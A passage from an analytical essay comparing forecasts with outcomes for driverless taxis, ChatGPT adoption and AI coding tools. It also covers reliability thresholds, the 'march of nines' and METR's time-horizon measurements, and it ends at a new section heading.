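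Even when a city gets the service can be ambiguous. In Dallas, people on a waiting list could ride from February 2026, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on August 4 that anyone could. A forecast of "Dallas by June" would be right only if opening to the waiting list counts.

Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet numbers, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and around 100 or fewer in most of the areas that opened in 2026 (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The service is therefore spread less evenly than the number of cities suggests.

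Waymo's growth in California appears to have slowed since the spring. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed the data Waymo must report to the state's regulator. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above its April peak. Ridership dipped in July and August, around the time of a pause in freeway service. Waymo's cars drove nearly 48 percent of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41 percent the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas.

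The California data also allow a rough check on the national figure. The state had a little over 2,100 of Waymo's cars, so each gave about 170 rides a week. If the cars elsewhere were as busy, the whole fleet of 4,000 would give about 680,000 rides a week. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so the true figure is likely between 500,000 and 680,000.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. The forecast was plausible, since the growth rate of the previous two years would have taken the company past a million in October. But in early December it looks like another overprediction, and California's decision in November to bar Waymo from freeways makes it harder to reach. According to Collins, the company also planned to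 have 8,000 cars by the end of the year, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla carried its first taxi passengers in June 2025, in 10 to 12 cars with human supervisors (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Removing the supervisors took much longer, and Bonk described progress as slow in August 2026 (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). Tesla's taxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor on board by late July, and more than a million by September 3 (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

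On December 2, 2026, Tesla announced that its taxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June. According to a website that relies on public data and crowdsourced reports, Tesla's taxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles. Some are Cybercabs, two-door cars without a steering wheel or pedals. They operate in Austin and Dallas and are due to start in Miami on December 10.

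As with Waymo, some of Tesla's newer service areas have few cars. It had only 34 in Houston in October, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). Shareholders approved a pay package for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that includes a target of one million taxis in operation, more than 700 times the estimated fleet.

In 2019, Tesla promised driverless taxis run by the owners of its cars. Taken literally, that promise is still unfulfilled. If a service that uses cars Tesla itself owns counts, the promise was fulfilled more than five years late.

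Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, was far too cautious about when it could carry passengers itself. In 2022, according to Agrawal and colleagues, it said the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. In September 2025 it opened free driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas. The 2022 forecast may still prove right if it meant driverless cars in general use.

### Did forecasters become too cautious?

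After so many missed dates, forecasters risked becoming too pessimistic. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility, a car-industry research firm, presented a new outlook as a reality check on the hype of five years earlier. It expected driverless taxis to stay within carefully mapped areas and not to become widespread within a decade. It forecast that in 2035 companies would sell fewer than 800,000 vehicles worldwide for driverless taxis and similar services, and that fewer than 6 percent of new cars and other light vehicles would have any Level 4 function.

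Three years later, the taxis do operate within mapped areas, and most Americans still live outside them. The figure of 800,000 seems cautious only when compared with the forecasts of the 2010s. Waymo plans to add 12,000 cars in 2027. From there, annual sales would have to grow about 70 percent a year to reach 800,000 in 2035. Other companies' cars would lower the required growth rate, especially in China, which S&P expected to lead in volume. Still, there is no sign in Waymo's or Tesla's present numbers that S&P set its ceiling too low. One of its analysts even thought it quite likely that volumes would reach the hundreds of thousands before 2030.

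The superforecaster Dan Mayland also looks a little too optimistic so far. He forecast that driverless cars would provide 2.2 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. This assumed annual doubling, which would mean about a million driverless rides a week in late 2026, the same as Waymo's missed target. Waymo's 500,000 to 680,000 rides a week are roughly 0.5 to 0.7 percent of American ride-hailing trips, if the total number of trips has not changed. Tesla's rides would raise the driverless share somewhat.

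Mayland told Reynolds that his own forecast would be too low if regulators were permissive and Musk converted many existing Teslas into driverless taxis at once. It would be too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash, because one year without growth would leave a quantity forecast to double annually at half its predicted level. Waymo's experience in California in 2026 has been closer to the second case, although the company says the freeway incidents there caused no collisions or injuries.

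He could still be right. His forecast of 2.2 percent of trips equals about 2.1 million rides a week. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each as busy as the Californian ones, would provide 3.4 million, or 3.6 percent of trips. If each car were half as busy, the fleet would fall short of his forecast. Reaching the median expert's 7 percent would take about 39,000 cars at the Californian rate, nearly twice as many as Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027.

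Forecasts written since 2023 have been much more accurate than the promises of the 2010s, and there is little sign yet that they underpredicted the number of rides or vehicles.

### A private car that drives anywhere

Passengers in some American cities can now hail a driverless car, but nobody can buy one that will take them wherever they want to go. Many of the early forecasts did not distinguish between these two events, though those that specified a level of automation did. In the literature that Agrawal and colleagues reviewed, the median forecast was 5 years until Level 4 cars became available and 13 years for Level 5.

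Driverless taxis came before privately owned driverless cars, according to S&P Global Mobility, because a taxi can spread the cost of expensive sensors and computers over 20 or more hours of work a day, and its operator saves the driver's wages. The firm did not expect enough private buyers to pay an extra five-figure sum for the same equipment. A taxi company can also refuse trips outside the area it has mapped and tested, while an owner would want the car to cope with unfamiliar roads and with situations too rare to have come up in testing.

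Carmakers have brought parts of the technology to private cars. Mercedes-Benz said in 2018 that by 2020 some of its models would let drivers take their eyes off the road. By 2023 it had such a system in Germany, but only for limited-access roads and speeds below 60 kilometers an hour. Tesla has said that private buyers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that these buyers could not use them because the car has no controls for a human driver.

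S&P forecasts no Level 5 cars, which could drive in any conditions without human help, before 2035. In 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said such cars would never exist. Other forecasts have not yet reached their dates. In 2021 Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, expected to sell self-driving cars to private buyers by 2030. She was counting on technology from Cruise, whose taxi business General Motors stopped funding in December 2024.

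## Chatbots and coding tools: growth that few forecast

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with almost no publicity, and its own staff expected little from it. The day before, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told them to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider, which cites *The New York Times*.

### Guesses inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in *The Atlantic* that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes. OpenAI soon announced that the chatbot had reached 1 million users within five days, ten times the highest guess for the whole week. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traces the 1 million figure to one tweet by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and gives no strong reason to doubt him, though he had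 an interest in promoting the product.

An account of the launch on the website techyes (2024) describes a poll on the messaging service Slack in which most employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Someone suggested a million, which others called wildly optimistic. If the employees were guessing for the first week, most guesses had level errors between 20 and 100. The two accounts disagree about the highest guess, so they may describe different polls, or one poll that people remember differently.

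Both accounts appeared about a year or more after the launch, and people enjoy telling such stories after a success. But the team's plans fit the low guesses. It gave up Thanksgiving to finish the release in two weeks, and planned to wait until after the holidays to look at what users wanted. Nick Turley, who led the product, has said he would not have released it just before a holiday if he had known how big it would be.

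Altman sounded bolder in public. In a launch-day thread that Willison (2025) reprints, he wrote that language interfaces would be "a big deal", though he called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. He gave no date or number of users, so nobody can check whether the prediction was accurate.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have forecast ChatGPT's user numbers before its launch. The product was unannounced, but outsiders could still have forecast how many people would talk to any chatbot each week by 2025. Nobody seems to have done that either, so there is no forecast to call too low. A forecaster who had thought about the question might have given a high number.

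The closest forecasts on record concern AI's abilities rather than its adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Their median estimate was 9.6 years until AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, and 10 years until it could give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer. Both estimates point to 2026. ChatGPT could do a fair job of both in late 2022, though it made frequent mistakes, so the median forecasts were more than three years too late.

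### From 1 million users to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT's early growth was probably slower than commonly claimed. AI Impacts traced the often-cited figure of 100 million users within two months to Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, puts more trust in a *New York Times* report of more than 30 million users after two months, which came from two people who knew OpenAI's figures. AI Impacts also found that the game Pokémon GO had grown faster, but still considers ChatGPT's growth an outlier.

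Later figures come from OpenAI and count weekly users:

| Date | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | more than 900 million |
| July 2026 | just under 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| Early December 2026 | about 1.2 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. By then OpenAI had started to expect too much growth. Palazzolo and Woo report in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It probably had between 800 and 900 million then, a level error of 0.8 to 0.9, which is a small miss compared with those of 2022.

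In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users. CTV News reports that this figure covers the company's models as a whole, so it is a broader count than ChatGPT's weekly users.

The jump between July and September is harder to interpret. ChatGPT had taken about five months to add its previous 100 million weekly users, then added about 200 million in two or three. Growth may have sped up, but the method of counting could also have contributed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The researchers counted people with accounts by their logins, and visitors without accounts by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Someone with two accounts counts twice, as does someone who uses both a phone and a laptop without logging in. It is unclear when OpenAI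 began to include visitors without accounts in its public figures, or whether it still counts this way.

Even if a third of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were duplicates, 800 million people would remain, so double counting cannot explain the growth since 2022.

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, or about one in twelve weekly users. OpenAI had reported more than 50 million in February, but that figure left out business plans, so the number of subscribers may have less than doubled.

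### When researchers expected AI to write code

Grace and colleagues also asked in the 2016 survey when an AI system would be able to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. The median of 36 answers was 8.2 years, or about 2024.

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a model trained on public code, and GitHub used it in Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot could write a quicksort function from a one-line description, about three years before the survey's median date. One could object that the survey described a system given only a specification and some examples of lists being sorted, whereas Codex had seen many quicksort programs in training, but the difference would have mattered little to a programmer who wanted the function.

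Researchers who answered closer to the event made less accurate forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which the median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to write Python code within ten years. That points to 2029, eight years after Copilot appeared. Only 11 people answered this version of the question, and their estimates ranged from 2 to 100 years, so the later date may be due to chance.

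The wording of the question probably did not make the date later. Respondents gave the number of years until the event reached a stated probability, and this format tends to produce earlier dates than asking for the probability by a stated year.

In both surveys, researchers also expected robots to manage some physical tasks before software could write code, but programming has moved far ahead of physical work. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee after 5.6 years, well before the Python milestone. In 2019 the median was 5.5 years for assembling IKEA furniture, and 10 years for both writing code and a milestone about autonomous vehicles.

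AI Impacts repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and 2023, even for tasks that AI could arguably already do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the expected dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average between those two surveys. Since a year had also passed, the average expected wait shrank by two years. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

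The 2023 survey added harder programming tasks. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could download and fine-tune a large language model (train it further for a particular purpose) on its own. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get a system to do it within a year, whether or not the lab chose to try.

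By that definition, the fine-tuning forecast looks about two years too late. RE-Bench includes a task on fine-tuning a small language model, and AI had passed the expert level on the benchmark by the end of 2025. The task comes with starting code, which makes it a little easier than the survey's, but a laboratory with a year to work on it could surely have overcome that difference. As of late 2026, coding agents can also build payment websites. Nobody has formally resolved either question.

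### Sales of coding tools

AI coding tools gained customers quickly, which their ability to write code did not guarantee. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by early September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue above $2.5 billion.

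OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own coding agent. Kahn (2026) reported on March 4 that the agent had 1.6 million users. OpenAI later reported more than 2 million weekly users, and by mid-April there were 4 million, according to NeuronFeed (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The number of users was doubling about once a month. These counts, too, include occasional users.

No widely scored survey included a question about the revenue of coding tools alone. The best comparison is the AI Digest survey, whose median revenue forecast of $16 billion for three AI companies was about half the actual figure. The same respondents overestimated how well AI would score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that some had argued that companies tune their models for this test and that scores rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and could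 not fully explain why the best score stopped at 81 percent. Customers were evidently willing to pay for coding tools without the higher score that respondents had expected.

In its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project predicted that general assistants, which might order a meal or add up a month's expenses, would struggle to attract users, while specialized coding agents would begin to transform programmers' work. The group later judged both predictions about right. It was less accurate about how people would use the agents. It expected programmers to send them instructions through office messaging services such as Slack, but this was uncommon.

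### The 90 percent forecast

The best-known forecast about coding was too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and how its parts should fit together.

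Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the software industry's new code, the forecast was wrong at its deadline in September 2025. In spring 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share of his company's code at 20 to 30 percent. At Google the share was about half by the autumn, and many ordinary companies were surely behind Google.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Most listeners had heard a much broader claim in March. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but nobody counts all the code written across the industry, so there is still no agreement on whether the forecast came true more broadly.

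Similar-sounding statements about AI coding can describe different things. techyes' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes Altman as saying in October 2025 that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users." An engineer who asks Codex one question and types everything else by hand is a Codex user. The statement describes how many engineers used the tool, and would be true even if AI had written very little of the code.

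Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI can be misleading. Suppose a programmer who writes 1,000 lines a week starts using an agent that adds 9,000 lines a week of tests and throwaway scripts. AI now writes 90 percent of the code, but the programmer still writes as much by hand as before. The team gets more done only if the added lines were needed.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

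METR tried to measure output more directly. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models from Anthropic. Without random assignment, developers might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it is.

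The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, but it lengthened them by 19 percent, so the tasks took more than one and a half times as long as expected. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent. The participants also knew their projects unusually well, so AI could help them less than it might help a newcomer. The result shows that programmers can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, but it does not show that AI slowed down most programmers in early 2025.

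METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. The larger problem was that some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI probably helped most. METR concluded that its figures probably understated the benefit and began redesigning the experiment.

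Surveys give much larger numbers. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI had roughly doubled their coding speed. Such answers are weak evidence of actual speed after METR's first trial, but the tools had improved by the time of the survey, and the staff may have been right. The AI Futures Project adds that even a true doubling would speed up AI research as a whole by much less, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

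### Which quantity did forecasters underpredict?

Revenue is the clearest case, because the AI Digest's respondents gave a figure for a fixed date. The evidence on use is thinner. OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated use of ChatGPT in its first week, but nobody outside the company seems to have made a forecast. Three years later, OpenAI set itself a target that was slightly too high. The best-known forecasts of 2025 were too high for both the share of code that AI writes and programmers' output.

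High revenue does not show that customers get more done, though. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and by the second trial some developers would not work without it. Such users will keep paying for a tool whether or not it makes them faster. METR published the slowdown in July 2025, and anyone who used it to forecast demand would have expected weak sales, but Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $500 million less than two months later.

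## Reliability thresholds

Claude Code was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year when programmers still had to correct its mistakes, while Waymo took five years to get from its first driverless ride to a service open to the public. One explanation for the difference is that each use of AI has its own reliability threshold, the success rate above which a system is worth using, given the harm from its errors and the effort of checking its work. A forecaster who tracks rising success rates without knowing the threshold can predict deployment too early or too late.

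### When a system pays

Suppose that each success is worth b, each failure costs c, and each attempt costs m to run. If nobody checks the output, a system with success rate p earns on average pb − (1 − p)c − m per attempt. That is more than zero when

p > (c + m)/(b + c).

Let b be 1 and m be 0. If a failure costs 2, because someone has to undo the damage, the system is worth deploying if it succeeds more than 67 percent of the time. A serious crash might cost 10,000 times the profit on a taxi ride, in which case the system has to succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time.

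Now suppose a person checks every output at cost v and throws away the failures. The average gain becomes pb − v − m, and with m still at 0 the system pays when

p > v/b.

If checking an output costs a fifth of what a success is worth, deployment is worthwhile at any success rate above 20 percent. The damage a failure would do doesn't affect this threshold, because the check catches every failure.

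Human checking works well for drafting and coding, because a reader can delete a bad paragraph and a programmer can test a change before it reaches customers. A driving error has to be caught as it happens, so whoever checks the car must watch the road for the whole trip, which takes about as much paid time as driving. Even a perfect car would save a taxi company almost nothing if the company still paid someone to watch it. To save money, the company has to reach the reliability threshold for running cars unchecked, or use remote assistance to share one helper among many cars. A private owner is already in the car and watches for free, which helps explain why Tesla can sell supervised driving software.

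*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between tools that assist a person and systems that act alone. It credits human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. According to the paper, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

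Real checkers miss some failures. If a checker misses a share q of them, the threshold rises to (v + qc)/(b + qc). With v at 0.2 and a failure cost of 10, missing one failure in ten raises the threshold from 20 percent to 60 percent. With a failure cost of 10,000, the same miss rate puts the threshold back above 99.9 percent. People can also misjudge the cost of checking, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they thought AI was saving them time.

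Coding does not have a single reliability threshold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, compared production software to driving in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, since one mistake in it can expose the personal data of millions of people. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people build casual projects by accepting whatever the AI writes.

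### Long tasks and the march of nines

Small failure rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 99 percent of such tasks without an error, it would need to get each step right 99.99 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and try again, so it should do better than the formula predicts. An agent that has sent money to the wrong account may be unable to get it back.

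Engineers count high success rates in nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold. If failures halve every year, a tenfold cut takes about 3.3 years, and going from one failure in ten to one in a million takes about 17. It is hard to tell from test scores how much work remains, because going from 90 to 99 percent adds nine points and going from 99 to 99.9 adds less than one, although both cut failures tenfold.

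Karpathy calls this a "march of nines" and says that every nine takes the same amount of work. He told Patel that Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there, though he was unsure of the number. That is roughly 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, somewhat faster than halving failures every year. At that pace, going from one failure in ten to one in a million, which is five nines, would take 8 to 12 years.

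A friend at Google's self-driving project once took him on a half-hour drive through Palo Alto, on highways and ordinary streets, and nobody had to intervene. Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* quotes him as saying that the ride was in 2013 and that he thought at the time that self-driving was imminent. He told Patel the ride was in "2014 or something like that".

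One good drive is weak evidence of reliability. A car that needed help once an hour on average would still complete about 60 percent of half-hour drives without help. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 trips, a tester needs about 300 trips in a row without a failure. For less than one failure in a million trips, the tester needs about 3 million. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as much testing to confirm, even if it takes no more engineering work than the previous one.

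Waymo does much of its testing in simulation, where engineers can turn one odd event into thousands of variations. When its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, talked to an investor for *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Waymo's cars had driven more than 15 million miles without a driver and tens of billions of miles in simulation. But the simulated pedestrians and drivers have to behave realistically, and the engineers need to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

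Dolgov said that a company could combine current AI models and have a great demo "almost out of the box", or a system that assists a human driver. He said the really hard problems were in the remaining 0.0001 percent, which is literally one case in a million, although he also spoke of 0.001 percent. He did not estimate how much of the total work a demonstration represents. Karpathy's rule implies that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time represents roughly a sixth of the work, because it has one of the six nines needed for one failure in a million.

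### What average success leaves out

The threshold formulas use only the average success rate, but two systems with the same average can differ greatly in usefulness if one's failures are easier to predict. Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of customers' requests. If it fails only on certain recognizable types of request, a company can send those to its staff and let the agent handle the rest unchecked. If it fails at random, the company has to check everything or accept the errors.

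Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tried to measure such differences. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run every task five times | Whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources |
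| Robustness | Reword instructions, make tools fail, change data formats | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is | How well its confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are |

One measure of outcome consistency doubles the agent's success rate on each task, subtracts 1 and squares the result. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that grants the same refund request three times out of five scores only 0.04.

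The version in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The team gave them 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench in which the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

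Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction.

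Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rates better, and they broke fewer rules. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. On GAIA, however, newer models had become no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, which they must do if a company wants staff to check only the doubtful cases.

Agents may fail less often than they did in 2024 despite these results, because the researchers designed the overall score to be separate from accuracy. An agent can become much more accurate while its score barely rises, and a company deciding whether to use it would count that accuracy as progress. The researchers concede that a perfectly accurate model would automatically be consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Their study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and they have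 not yet tested products such as Claude Code.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure how long a task a model can complete at a given level of reliability. METR has the model attempt every task several times and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time a skilled person needs. Where METR has no usable record of that time, it estimates it. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

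A model's horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes at 50 percent, but only a little over one hour at 80 percent. In May, METR added the Mythos preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

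Occasional failures on very easy tasks account for part of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. METR recalculated the results for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to slope so gently to fit the failures on short tasks. Using a model without checking its work depends on the model avoiding such failures.

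METR's formula also gives a rough estimate of how long each additional nine of reliability takes. The horizon at success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.58. If β stays the same, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by about 1.5, and cutting failures tenfold, which adds one nine, takes nearly six doublings. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, each nine would take just under two years, similar to the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla.

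The estimate is sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR found that other reasonable curves raised the 80 percent horizon of recent models by as much as 100 percent and lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent. With a 50 percent horizon of 9 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2.2 hours, gaining a nine of reliability would take a little over one year. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those.

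Outside analysts disagree about how far the time horizons can be relied on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so failures may not fall at a steady rate even if the doubling time is steady.

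METR publishes no 99 percent horizon. It says measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble those at 50 and 80 percent. That is plausible, but few businesses would let an agent work unchecked if it failed one time in five, so the published figures are for success rates well below those that matter most for automation.

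METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks and none met the standard for an employee.

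METR has begun to include less tidy work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Who decides what a failure costs

The formulas treat c as a known cost, but for a driverless car it depends partly on politics. If only the harm mattered, a car that crashed as often as a human driver and cost the same to run would be good enough. By August 2024, Waymo's cars had 3.5 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company's figures. But Dolgov told George that people hold a new technology to a higher standard. Waymo therefore also compares its cars with a model of a driver who always pays attention, though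 Dolgov wondered whether such a driver exists.

If the public minds a machine's crash k times as much as a person's, the machine has to crash k times less often. Waymo's 2024 record would satisfy a public that minded machine crashes three times as much, but not ten times as much. If failures halve every year, meeting a standard ten times stricter takes another 3.3 years, the same as adding any other nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. Regulators can also change the standard abruptly, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 despite the company's safety record.

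People seem willing to tolerate more errors from chatbots. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Yet ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Many of them may be asking questions where a wrong answer does little harm, or may not notice the errors.

Reliability thresholds make it easy to explain any outcome after the fact. Whether or not a product spreads, someone can attribute the result to how much damage its failures did. The threshold helps a forecaster only if someone estimates, before the product arrives, how much damage failures will do and how much effort it will take to check for them.

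### Can reliability jump?

The 17-year calculation assumes steady progress, but a new model generation can bring a sudden gain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that the best 50 percent horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 with a model released two and a half months after its predecessor. The 95 percent confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain may have been small or very large. Progress at 80 percent success has also been uneven. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, describes near stagnation after GPT-4, followed by rapid gains as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

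Patel raised a related objection with Karpathy. Developers of self-driving cars spent years teaching their systems to recognize what was on the road and handle unfamiliar situations, but today's general models already have much of that ability. Putting AI to work in a new field might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still make many mistakes, but he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

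How much a jump in reliability matters depends on how far away the required threshold is. The 80 percent horizon, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, nearly tripled between Opus 4.6 and the Mythos preview, whose results METR published 11 weeks apart. Assuming the same curve relating success to task length as before, a task that the earlier model failed one time in ten would now fail about one time in 17. A product that is profitable at 94 percent success could go on sale after a single such release, but one that can tolerate only one failure in a million would still need its failure rate to fall by a factor of roughly 60,000.

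## From matching humans on a benchmark to commercial use

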